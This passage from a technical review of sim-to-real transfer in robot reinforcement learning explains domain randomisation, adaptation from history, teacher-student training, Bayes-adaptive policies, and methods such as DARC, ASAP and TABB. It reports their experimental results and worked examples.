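For the Rubik's cube, a standard program worked out the moves and the hand only had to carry them out. A full scramble took 43 successful turns and flips. Over ten trials, the best policy averaged 26.8, reached the halfway mark in six and completed the sequence in two. The policy with manual ranges averaged 1.8. The best policy relied on sensors inside the cube to report the angles of the faces, and it never completed the sequence when cameras had to supply them. Akkaya and colleagues estimate that training for the cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. Simulation has since become faster. *Isaac Gym* (2021), a simulator that runs on graphics processors,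 took under 6 hours to reach a level of simulated block turning that had taken OpenAI about 17 hours.

### Did the hand learn to adapt?

In the 2018 experiments, policies with and without memory learned equally fast in a single simulated world. After training with full randomisation, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 on the real hand, while two versions without it reached 3.5 and 3. Memory therefore seems to have helped the policy cope with varied dynamics, rather than with the task itself.

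Akkaya and colleagues tested for adaptation more directly, in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at roughly 4 seconds. This could partly reflect the cube's awkward random starting position, so they also erased the policy's memory mid-trial, leaving the cube and the physics unchanged. The next flip took longer, then times fell again. Changing the physics without erasing the memory caused a similar delay and more failures, probably because the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. When they disabled one of the hand's joints at random, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, though performance never fully recovered.

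Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was little better than chance at the start of an episode but later rose above 80%. For mass, its accuracy reached only 50–60% on the Rubik's cube. They suggest that mass matters less there because the hand turns the cube slowly instead of tossing it.

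### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much reward a policy trained in many simulated worlds can lose compared with the best policy for the real world. They assume that there are M equally likely simulated worlds and that the real world is one of them. As in the epistemic POMDP, the agent does not know which world it is in. They also assume that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return across these worlds, and that in every world the agent can get from any state to any other in an average of at most D steps.

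If every pair of worlds differs clearly in the effect of at least one action in one state, the loss over H steps grows no faster than log³ H. If some worlds are nearly identical, the loss grows roughly as √H at most, so making an episode four times as long about doubles the bound on total loss and halves the bound per step. Chen and colleagues also prove that in some problems every policy must lose on the order of √H. If the policy has no memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

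The proof compares the trained policy with a simple one that experiments, rules out worlds and then acts on what it has found. If the simple policy loses at most C in any world, its losses across all M worlds add up to at most MC. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its total loss is no larger. In the worst case, all of that loss occurs in the real world, so the trained policy loses at most MC there.

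Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied systems like the one-dimensional example, but with several state variables, random noise and a cost that grows with the square of the errors and actions. The controller has no memory. The engineer estimates the unknown parameters θ from N experiments, which also gives a region that very probably contains the true values. Writing C(K, θ) for the cost of controller K, they compared three methods:

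- *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate θ̂ as exact and minimises C(K, θ̂).
- Domain randomisation minimises the average of C(K, θ) over the region.
- Robust control minimises the largest value in the region of C(K, θ) − C(K(θ), θ), the extra cost compared with the ideal controller K(θ) for those parameters.

One example shows how ignoring uncertainty can leave a system unstable. The true system is x′ = 1.05x + u plus noise, but the coefficient 1.05 is estimated as 1.01. Certainty equivalence treats this estimate as exact and, because the objective penalises large actions heavily, gives a gain of only 0.0424. This gain would multiply x by 0.968 per step in the estimated system, but it multiplies x by 1.008 in the true one, so x keeps growing. Robust control over a range of coefficients that includes 1.05 and lies between 0.3 and 1.8 gives a gain that stabilises the true system.

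With enough data, the extra cost of all three methods falls in proportion to 1/N. Fujinami and colleagues proved that domain randomisation achieves the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor, if it samples uniformly from the region around the estimate. Certainty equivalence also achieves this rate. Their limit for robust control is worse:

domain randomisation: tr(HF⁻¹)/N
robust control: d‖HF⁻¹‖/N

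Here d is the number of unknown parameters, H measures how much errors in them raise the cost, and F measures how much the experiments reveal about them. Roughly, the first expression adds up each parameter's contribution, while the second multiplies the largest contribution by d. If one of ten parameters contributes 10 and the rest contribute 0.1 each, the first expression gives 10.9 and the second gives 100. Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that robust control must be this much worse, but it converged more slowly in their simulations.

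With little data, the order can reverse. For many systems, the guarantee for robust control takes effect after far fewer experiments than the guarantees for the other two methods. In simulations, robust control and domain randomisation both stabilised a system with three state variables using less data than certainty equivalence needed. This early advantage has not been proved for domain randomisation.

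Both theories assume that the real system is one of the simulated systems or, when parameters are continuous, close to some of them. Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when the simulator's equations are wrong, as they usually are in robotics.

### Choosing what to randomise, and how widely

A range that is too narrow can exclude the real dynamics. In the one-dimensional example, an engineer who assumes that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5 would choose k = 1.2, the gain that performs best in the worst case, but this gain is unstable if b is actually 2.

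Ranges that are too wide cause other problems. A policy without memory becomes overcautious or, if b can vary by more than a factor of 11, cannot succeed at all. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large randomisation makes learning diverge, and its method begins to widen the ranges only once the policy's success rate is high enough. For continuous parameters, wider ranges also raise Chen and colleagues' theoretical limit on the loss. That limit is divided by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one, and doubling the width of ten independent ranges makes this probability about a thousand times smaller.

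Wider ranges do not help if the simulator leaves out the effect that matters. OpenAI's 2018 hand managed only a few rotations in a row with a ball, perhaps because the team had not randomised anything related to rolling. Blocks also sometimes caught in a screw hole that was missing from the simulated hand. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes further examples, such as a battery whose voltage drops during fast movements, so that the motors deliver less torque than in simulation. Random or adversarial forces can cover some of these omissions, which is why Akkaya and colleagues added forces from untrained random networks.

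Which effects need to be randomised also depends on the controller. Peng and colleagues found randomised timing essential, but *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) found randomised delays unnecessary for a policy that outputs four actions at a time, because most of those actions run with little delay. For language-model agents that use software tools, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) randomises noisy text and temporary software errors instead of physics.

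Engineers often set ranges by judgement, and *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) points out that such choices carry no guarantee and reflect the engineer's own experience. That work adjusts the ranges using trials on the real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, use a language model for much of the work:

1. The model writes reward functions as code, with instructions to favour safe and smooth movement. The best one produces an initial policy in the unrandomised simulator.
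2. A program changes one physical parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which the initial policy still succeeds.
3. The model reads these limits, selects which parameters to randomise and proposes a range for each. It does this several times, and each proposal yields a new policy.

Ma and colleagues found that using the limits from the second step directly as ranges worked less well, because those limits can still be too wide. On a real four-legged robot, policies from the full method walked 34% faster and 20% further than a policy with human-designed rewards and ranges. The rewards and ranges both differed, so these figures do not measure the effect of the ranges alone. The method also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball for minutes at a time, a task that had no earlier human-designed settings to copy.

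The second step varies parameters separately, so it can miss a combination that makes the policy fail, such as low friction with a heavy load. Ma and colleagues also could not use simulation to determine which of the final policies was best, because each had trained on different ranges, so they had to compare them on the robot.

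## Can a policy work out the dynamics from its own recent experience?

In the one-dimensional example, a policy with memory can calculate the motor strength b from a single push and then choose a better gain than one fixed in advance. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if no single policy is optimal in both of two contexts, they share at least one state where the optimal actions differ, so knowing the context helps there.

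The real robot has no sensor for b or for friction, but it does have a record of its recent actions and their effects.

### When recent data do not contain the answer

A policy can estimate b from its recent experience only if it acts. In x′ = 1.2x + bu, the term bu is zero when u is 0, so a controller that holds the system still without using its motor learns nothing about the motor. If noise w also disturbs each step, the estimate (x′ − 1.2x)/u is off by w/u, so a push one tenth as strong gives an error ten times as large.

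When two parameters are unknown, the policy's own data may also be insufficient to determine both. Suppose the engineer knows neither coefficient in x′ = ax + bu, and the policy always uses u = −kx. Each step then multiplies the error by a − bk. With k = 1, the pairs a = 1.2, b = 1 and a = 1.4, b = 1.2 both give a factor of 0.2, so no amount of data collected with that gain can distinguish them. Switching to k = 0.5 would distinguish them, because the factors become 0.7 and 0.8. Failing to distinguish two sets of parameter values does no harm if they have the same effect whatever the policy does, because the best action is then the same for both.

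Actions that reveal the dynamics are sometimes dangerous. A hard push near the edge of the table would show how slippery the table is, but it might knock the box off. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, point out that a walking robot without a good policy for rocky ground may damage itself while collecting even three to five minutes of data there. It has to adapt within a fraction of a second, using whatever its ordinary steps reveal.

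### Estimating the parameters

The most literal approach is *online system identification*, in which one network estimates the physical parameters while another acts on the estimate. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, trained both in simulation:

1. Draw the parameters μ at random and train a single "universal" policy that receives the state and the true μ.
2. Run this policy under many values of μ and record its movements.
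3. Train a second network to predict μ from a history of three time steps.
4. Run the policy on the second network's predictions instead of the true values. Record these movements together with the true μ, add them to the data and retrain the second network. Repeat a few times.

Without step 4, the combined system did much worse than the universal policy given the true parameters. The second network had trained only on movements the policy made when given those parameters. Its first error led the policy to a poor action, which produced movements unlike the training data and so larger errors. After three to five rounds of retraining, the combined system nearly matched the policy given the true parameters on four simulated tasks, including a hopping robot on floors of unknown friction.

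On a pendulum task with poles and weights up to about twice the training maximum, the combination of policy and estimator clearly beat the policy that received the true values, which it had never trained on. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator moved between familiar values, in effect switching among policies that already worked. A physically wrong estimate can therefore be more useful than the true value. They did not test the method on hardware, and they leave open how well it copes with many unknown parameters at once.

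### A teacher that knows the physics

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), by Kumar and colleagues, drops the requirement that the estimate be physically correct. It is a form of *teacher-student training*, in which a teacher learns with privileged information that only the simulator can supply, and a student learns to act without it.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder compresses them into 8 numbers, which the walking policy receives along with the robot's state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the 8 numbers come to represent the aspects of the physics that should change the robot's behaviour. In the second phase, another network learns to predict the 8 numbers from the last half second of states and actions.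 As in Yu and colleagues' fourth step, its training data come from runs in which the robot acts on its predictions. The two phases took about 27 hours in total on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods in simulation, with physical parameters that changed at random about once a second and ranged slightly beyond those in training. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true 8 numbers. Ordinary domain randomisation, which doesn't estimate the physics, succeeded in 62.4%. Predicting the 17 physical values directly did worse on this task, at 56.5%. A method that tunes the 8 numbers from trials in the test environment succeeded in only 41.7%, because the physics kept changing before it could finish tuning.

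RMA ran on the real robot, a four-legged machine weighing about 12 kg, without further training. Most indoor results come from five trials each.

- It stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials and crossed foam and a mattress in all of them.
- It crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90% of runs.
- Outdoors, it never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It succeeded in 70% of trials on the steps of a hiking trail and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles.
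- It carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although training had stopped at 6 kg.

In one run over the oil, two of the eight numbers shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the robot regained its rhythm. This is good evidence that the network had detected the change.

With the adaptation network switched off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward under loads above 8 kg. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of adaptation, because the policy had trained with an input that it no longer received. In simulation, it scored 52.1%, well below a policy trained without that input from the start, which Kumar and colleagues did not run on the robot.

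Teacher-student training is still in use. *Humanoid SRL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the teacher and student at the same time rather than in two phases, then runs the student on a humanoid with a third arm.

### Memory without a separate estimator

A policy with memory can also adapt without an explicit estimate of the dynamics by learning what to remember during training, as Peng and colleagues' recurrent pushing policy and OpenAI's robot hand did.

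This is simpler to set up but can be harder to learn. When Kumar and colleagues gave a single network the whole half second of history, it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation. It also needed so much computation that the robot could run it only 10 times a second, whereas RMA runs its walking policy 100 times a second and its adaptation network 10 times a second. Scale may remove the difficulty in learning. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes one policy that controls various legged and wheeled robots in the real world and uses a long memory to improve as it goes.

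### Acting on a belief

All these designs react to evidence. None of them is told when evidence is worth seeking, which is a question that Bayesian decision theory answers exactly. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible context, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step:

new belief in c ∝ old belief in c × probability of the observed step in c

Suppose the table is equally likely to be slippery or rough, and the box slides a long way. If a long slide has probability 0.9 on a slippery table and 0.3 on a rough one, the arm's belief that the table is slippery rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

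Adding the belief to the state gives a new decision problem, the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. Its transitions average over the contexts the agent still considers possible, and its best policy is called *Bayes-optimal*. That policy explores only as far as exploring raises the expected return. For example, let a gentle push earn 5 on either table and reveal nothing, while a hard push earns 8 on a rough table, 0 on a slippery one, and reveals which it is. With one push left, the gentle push is better, by 5 to 4. With n pushes left, starting with a hard one is worth

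½ × 8n + ½ × 5(n − 1) = 6.5n − 2.5

against 5n for gentle pushes throughout, so from two pushes onwards the test pays for itself. If a hard push on a slippery table instead knocks the box to the floor and ends the episode, the test is worth 4n at best, and the arm should never find out.

Exact solutions can be computed only for tiny problems. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, approximate one by training a recurrent network on observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode markers. The network keeps its memory across several episodes in the same environment, and training maximises the total return over all of them, so the network can gain by using early steps to gather information. On slot-machine problems with 10 arms of unknown payout and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Bayes-optimal method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls it earned less than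 that method, 438.9 against 463.7. The same network matched the method when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning and not from what the network could represent.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) makes the belief explicit. A recurrent encoder turns the history into the mean and spread of a small vector that represents the environment. During training, a decoder uses this vector to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, including future steps. The policy receives the state, the mean and the spread, so it can take into account how uncertain the estimate is. Without the decoder and the spread, the method is essentially RL².

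In a small grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD took until the third episode to perform as well as a policy that was given the goal. The exact Bayes-optimal policy took until the second, and *posterior sampling*, which picks one possible goal from the belief and acts as if it were the real one, needed six. Zintgraf and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots, one of them with randomised physics. Of the methods they compared, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. Outside the training distribution, they expect the encoder's inference to be wrong and the policy to receive beliefs it cannot interpret. *VariBASed* (2026) combines a learned belief of this kind with planning.

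### What should the estimator learn from?

The designs so far train their estimators on different signals, and Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, compared three of them under the same conditions:

- **True parameters.** The estimator learns to output the simulator's own values, as in Yu and colleagues' method.
- **Next-state prediction.** The estimator outputs a vector that helps a second network predict the next state, and both learn from the prediction error.
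- **Policy loss.** The estimator has no target of its own. Training changes it in whatever way improves the policy.

In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) proposed the policy loss, arguing that a frozen policy needs only the information about the dynamics that is relevant to its own behaviour.

Iannotta and colleagues added an oracle, which receives the true parameters, and a context-blind policy, which sees only the current state. Their first task was a simulated pendulum, with gravity, length and mass each varied from 0.1 to 2 times its standard value. The table gives the mean return over ten training runs, with a transformer as the estimator. Values closer to zero are better.

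| Policy | Mass varies | Length varies | Gravity and length vary | All three vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −148 | −160 | −354 | −384 |
| Context-blind | −175 | −348 | −633 | −575 |
| True parameters | −163 | −212 | −407 | −420 |
| Next-state prediction | −175 | −240 | −496 | −415 |
| Policy loss | −165 | −221 | −418 | −382 |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much there is to gain. It is large for length and small for mass, where next-state prediction gained nothing. When all three parameters varied, an estimator trained with the policy loss did as well as the oracle. The architecture also mattered. When only the mass varied, an estimator that simply averaged over past steps did far worse than no estimator (−374 with true parameters as the target, −361 with the policy loss). Using 10 past steps mostly worked slightly better than using 30, probably because the policy must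 act on an incomplete record until it has collected all of them.

In the second task, a Franka Panda arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The simulator varied the box's mass and its friction with the table and the tool. A harder version also varied the box's centre of mass. On the real arm, each policy was tested five times on each of 12 combinations of surface and box. The table gives mean success rates over three training runs.

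| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | Simulation, centre of mass varies | Real arm, centre of mass varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97% | – | 95% | – |
| Context-blind | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| True parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Next-state prediction | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Policy loss | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

Next-state prediction did best on average. The policy loss produced the best single policies on the real arm (92%, and 63% with a varying centre of mass). However, one of its three runs in the harder version never learned the task, even in simulation, which lowered its mean.

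Iannotta and colleagues conclude that context-aware policies did best in every setting, and that the best training signal depends on the task. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first. With a varying centre of mass, the true-parameter policy had a lower return on the real arm than the context-blind policy (−570 against −541), and their success rates there differed by no more than two points in either version of the task. Results from the harder version also show two sources of failure. In simulation, the oracle succeeded 95% of the time and the best estimator 78%, a gap that comes from having to infer the context. The further drop to 48% on the real arm comes from differences that the simulator did not reproduce.

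The context-blind policy had no memory, so the study cannot show whether a separate estimator beats a recurrent policy. Iannotta and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

### When knowing the context does not help

Benjamins and colleagues found that simply appending true information about the context to the observation gave mixed results. This information cannot lower the best achievable return, because a policy can ignore it, but a network still has to learn what to do with the extra inputs.

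Visible context made learning faster and more stable for a simulated walker in a fluid of varying thickness, with fewer failures in testing. On the pendulum, with lengths from 1 to 2.2 times the standard, it made no meaningful difference to the mean return, and the policy without context did far better at some lengths. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, visible context helped when the pole's length and the time between actions varied, but the policy without context did much better when length and gravity varied. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancelled out, so the context carried little useful information.

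Two differences between the studies could explain why Benjamins and colleagues' pendulum result looks at odds with the large gain that Iannotta and colleagues measured for length. Iannotta and colleagues' range went down to a tenth of the standard length, so their policies had to cope with far more varied dynamics. Some of Benjamins and colleagues' training runs also failed altogether, which made their average less informative.

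Ndir and colleagues found a stronger case of harm. They had expected a policy given the true context to perform best. On a simulated four-legged robot with varying torso mass, it had by far the lowest score over the course of training, −20,673, against 57,552 for a policy without context and 62,282 for one that learned to infer the context through the policy loss. On a task where a car whose engine power varies must climb a hill, the policy given the true context scored about twice as high as the one that inferred it. These scores cover only training contexts and depend on how fast a policy learns as well as how well it finally performs.

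### Legged robots in 2026

Inference from history remains a standard tool for walking robots. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes policies that continuously estimate system parameters to cope with sensor noise and uncertain surroundings. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that under severe disturbances, networks such as RMA's reconstruct the physics poorly from history, so the robot reacts to trouble instead of anticipating it. For a two-legged robot carrying 80% of its own weight or walking on an oiled floor, they keep a policy that uses its own history but retrain it with data from the real robot. Kumar and colleagues' robot carried a payload equal to its own weight using history alone, but it had four legs, which makes balancing easier.

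## How much does a little data from the real system help?

Retraining a policy with data from the real machine, as Dai and colleagues did, means the transfer is no longer zero-shot, but it can correct errors that no randomisation range covers. Real data are slow and expensive to collect, so most methods combine a small amount with plentiful simulated data. Researchers call the system with plentiful data the *source* and the one where the policy must work the *target*.

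### Fitting the simulator's parameters

The simplest use of target data is *system identification*. Engineers record the robot's actions and movements, replay the actions in the simulator under many parameter settings, and keep the setting that best reproduces the recorded movements. This gives one value per parameter, which can be badly wrong if several settings fit equally well.

For example, suppose the system x′ = 1.2x + bu runs with gain k = 1, and a sensor measures the size of the error but not its sign. If 40% of the error remains after each step, b could be 0.8 (a factor of 0.4) or 1.6 (a factor of −0.4). An engineer who assumes b = 0.8 would choose the gain 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. If b is really 1.6, that gain multiplies the error by −1.2 at each step, which makes the system unstable. A gain of 0.9 keeps the system stable in both cases, with factors of 0.48 and −0.24.

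In *BayesSim*, Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019) therefore estimate a probability distribution over the parameters. They run the simulator under many random settings and train a network to infer, from each simulated trajectory, which settings could have produced it. Given the real trajectory, the network outputs a mixture of bell curves, which can have one peak at 0.8 and another at 1.6. Ramos and colleagues then draw from this distribution for domain randomisation, and report that the resulting policies were more robust and easier to train than those trained on uniform ranges.

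SimOpt, the method in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, alternates between training and fitting:

1. Train a policy on the current distribution of simulator parameters.
2. Run it a few times on the real robot and many times in simulation, under parameters drawn from that distribution.
3. Measure how far each simulated run differs from the real ones in what the sensors recorded.
4. Shift the distribution towards parameters with small differences, but only by a limited amount, because the policy has not trained far outside the old distribution. Then repeat.

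SimOpt uses a single bell curve, and one wide enough to cover both 0.8 and 1.6 would peak at 1.2, which the data rule out. But each round also collects data with a new policy, and the gain of 0.9 would show which of the two values is right, because it leaves 48% of the error with one and 24% with the other. The method needs no reward measurements on the real robot. With few real trials, it produced policies that opened a drawer and put a peg hanging from a soft rope into a hole.

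### Correcting the simulated actions

Like wider randomisation ranges, fitted parameters do not help if the simulator leaves out the effect that matters. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, learn a more general correction. Their robot, a 1.35-metre humanoid called the Unitree G1, had to imitate athletic movements from videos of people. The method has four steps:

1. Train policies in simulation to follow the movements, run them on the robot, and record its states and actions.
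2. Put the simulated robot in a recorded state and apply the recorded action a plus a correction Δa from a new network. Reward this network for bringing the robot close to the next recorded state and for keeping Δa small.
3. Freeze the network and build it into the simulator, so that action a now has the effect of a + Δa. Train the original policies further in this corrected simulator.
4. Run the retrained policies on the robot without the correction.

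Suppose the simulated motor has strength 1.2 and the real one 0.9. The network learns to reduce every action by a quarter, since 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. The simulated motor is then as weak as the real one, and the policy learns to push harder. Applying the same correction on the robot would weaken the real motor further.

Gao and colleagues first used other simulators in place of the real robot. When they replayed one-second recordings from one of these in the training simulator, the average error in body position was 80.8 mm with no correction, 77.6 mm with fitted parameters and 37.9 mm with ASAP. Over a quarter of a second, all three errors were between 19 and 20 mm, because they had little time to build up. They also compared retrained policies in a simulator called Genesis, where the average error on the hardest movements was 175 mm without retraining, 186 mm after retraining with fitted parameters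 and 129 mm after retraining with ASAP. On the easiest movements, fitted parameters did almost as well as ASAP (127 against 125 mm).

Collecting real data overheated the motors and broke two robots, so Gao and colleagues settled for 100 recorded movements instead of the more than 400 needed to correct all 23 joints. They corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is difficult to model. The error on a kick fell 18%, from 61.2 to 50.2 mm, and the error on a one-legged pose that was not in the data fell 30%, from 159 to 112 mm. These gains are useful, but they cover only two movements, and the team did not test fitted parameters on the robot.

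More data may not have helped much. In a simulated test, increasing the data from 4,300 to 43,000 samples reduced the retrained policy's error by only 0.65%.

### Making the motors match the simulator

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, change the robot instead of the simulator. In simulation, each joint moves towards its commanded angle like a damped spring. Real gears add friction, play and delay. Yamamori and colleagues give each joint a controller that runs 500 times a second and makes it behave like the simulated spring:

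- It calculates how the ideal spring would move and sends the current that should produce this movement, according to a rough model of the motor.
- It measures how far the joint deviates from the ideal movement and corrects the difference.
- It estimates any remaining disturbance, such as friction, and cancels it.

The feedback in the second step divides the effect of an error in the motor model by 1 plus the loop gain, which measures how strongly the controller reacts to deviations. With a loop gain of 49, a 50% error in the model causes a 1% error in the movement.

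In one test, a seven-joint robot arm traced a figure of eight. Its hand deviated from the simulated path by an average of 37 mm with the factory controller, 4.7 mm with a simple, manually tuned controller, and 1.3 mm with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from careful tuning alone.

Yamamori and colleagues also tried ASAP on this task. The learned correction reduced the gap but made the actions larger, which destabilised training in simulation. Results on the real arm were not much better than with the factory controller. However, their formula adds the correction to the action the robot carries out, whereas Gao and colleagues use the correction only inside the simulator. If Yamamori and colleagues ran the method as they describe it, the comparison gives little information about the original ASAP.

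The controller needs only a short test of each motor type to estimate its inertia and friction, with no recordings of the task. But it cannot correct errors outside the motors, such as floor friction, which Yamamori and colleagues still randomised when training a humanoid to walk. It also treats each joint's inertia as constant, which works for motors with high gear ratios but not for those that drive the joints almost directly.

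### Putting the mismatch into the reward

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) present a method called DARC in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. It changes the reward so that the agent avoids simulated events that would be unlikely on the real system, and leaves the simulator and the robot unchanged.

The derivation treats control as a problem of matching probabilities. In the target, the desired distribution over trajectories τ favours those that the real dynamics make likely and that earn a high reward:

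p(τ) ∝ p₁(s₁) ∏ p_target(s′|s, a) exp(Σ r(s, a))

In the source, a policy π produces trajectories with the distribution

q(τ) = p₁(s₁) ∏ p_source(s′|s, a) π(a|s)

Training brings q close to p by minimising the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over trajectories drawn from q. The starting-state terms cancel. Apart from a constant, minimising the rest is the same as maximising

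E_q[Σ (r(s, a) + log p_target(s′|s, a) − log p_source(s′|s, a) − log π(a|s))]

The last term encourages some randomness in the actions, as several standard algorithms do. The two terms before it are the correction, Δr. If a hard push carries the box across a gap with probability 0.5 in simulation but 0.05 on the real table, each simulated crossing gets a correction of log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real robot, so DARC estimates their ratio with two classifiers, which guess whether a piece of data came from the source or the target. One classifier sees the state, action and next state, while the other sees only the state and action. By Bayes' rule,

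Δr = log-odds of "target" given (s, a, s′) − log-odds of "target" given (s, a)

Suppose the data contain ten simulated hard pushes for every real one. Before the outcome is known, the odds that a push is real are 1 to 10. If the box crosses the gap, they fall to 1 to 100. The difference in log-odds is again −2.3. Without the second classifier, the agent would also lose reward for actions just because they are more common in the simulated data.

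Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on simulated robots with a joint that worked in the source but not in the target, and on a robot whose target world contained an extra obstacle. The agent collected ten source steps for every target step. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat training directly in the target, using 5 to 10 times less target experience. Training an agent in the source the ordinary way, then training it further in the target, did equally well on two of the tasks.

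They also measured how an agent learns to exploit a simulator. For the first 100,000 steps with one robot, they calculated Δr but left it out of the reward. Δr fell steadily because the agent was learning to rely on the joint that would not work in the target. Once they added Δr to the reward, Δr rose back to about zero.

### What the simulator never shows

DARC assumes that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source, and that the target's best policy earns about the same return in both. Suppose the real table is slippery and the simulated one is rough. On the real table, one hard push slides the box to the goal and earns 10. In simulation, the same push leaves the box halfway and earns 0. A series of gentle pushes earns 4 on either table. The agent never sees the successful slide, and the correction penalises the simulated result of the hard push because it would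 not happen on the real table. The agent therefore learns gentle pushes and earns 4 instead of 10.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise to the simulator so that more transitions become possible, but this may not be enough. For any action, the average correction in the simulator is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can never be positive. Suppose that, with the noise added, a hard push slides all the way in 1% of simulated attempts and 99% of real ones. The rare slide gets a bonus of 4.6, but the other 99% of simulated attempts get an equally large penalty, so the average correction is −4.5.

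Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* how much return DARC can lose when its assumptions fail. They trained simulated robots under normal gravity and tested them at 1.5 times normal gravity. The table gives average returns, including those for their own method, DARAIL.

| Robot | DARC, source | DARC, target | Best policy trained for target | DARAIL, target |
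|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 6,894 | 4,093 |
| Ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 5,320 | 3,472 |
| Walker2d | 4,130 | 257 | 4,254 | 4,409 |
| Reacher | −17.2 | −55.3 | −8.3 | −9.5 |

DARC makes the simulated trajectories resemble good trajectories in the target, but the same actions can lead to different movements there. DARAIL therefore trains a second policy to reproduce the sequence of states in DARC's simulated trajectories, without copying the actions. DARAIL gives more weight to simulated transitions that are likely in the target. This second stage uses one target step for every 100 source steps. Guo and colleagues found that giving DARC more target data did not close the gap.

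### No method leads on every change

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) suspected that such comparisons depended too much on test environments that each team had designed for its own method, so they built a shared benchmark, *ODRL*, in which all the targets are simulated. For walking robots, it varies friction and gravity from 0.1 to 5 times normal, limits how far joints can move, and changes the size of limbs. It also has mazes with changed layouts and a robot hand with restricted joints or shorter fingers. There are four settings, because the source and the target can each be *online*, where the agent can act and collect new data, or *offline*, where it has only a fixed dataset.

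In the fully online setting, each agent had a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. No method did best on every change. PAR, which penalises source data according to how poorly they match the target in a learned representation, did best on walking but failed with the hand. DARC was among the few methods that did reasonably well with the hand. No method achieved a meaningful score in the mazes.

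Training a standard algorithm on the pooled source and target data, with no correction, often worked well. In the two tasks where Lyu and colleagues compared returns in both environments, a high return in the source did not reliably predict a high return in the target.

With offline data, the agent cannot test a doubtful action, so the choice of source transitions to learn from matters more. In *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Long (2026) had a million source transitions and only 5,000 from the target. Earlier methods favour source transitions that resemble target ones, but a small difference can have large consequences. A 1 cm error hardly matters in the middle of the table, but at the edge it can make the box fall off.

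Their method, TABB, trains a network to predict the reward r̂ and next state ŝ′ that the same action would produce in the target. It then compares the estimated returns:

mismatch = |(r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′))|

The value function V is learned only from target data. When the agent learns how good each action is, it gives more weight to source transitions with a small mismatch. The policy learns only from target actions. When Liu and Long also trained the policy on source actions, the score in one task fell from 64.6 to 23.4.

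TABB did best on 9 of 12 walking tasks and 7 of 8 hand tasks. On the walking tasks, where an expert policy scores about 100, its average normalised score was 49, compared with 38 for the strongest alternative and 27 for training on pooled data without weights. The gains were uneven. When a hopping robot's body changed, TABB scored 63.5 and no other method exceeded 13.5, but when its friction changed, every method scored about 8. The weights also depend on predictions learned from very little target data, and Liu and Long's theoretical guarantee assumes these predictions are accurate.

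### Worlds learned from video

Engineers can also build the simulator from real data. In *real-to-sim reconstruction*, they recreate a real scene, including its objects and camera view, inside a physics simulator. SIMPLER does this for a common robot-arm set-up. The simulation can look like the real scene, but its physics still comes from hand-written equations.

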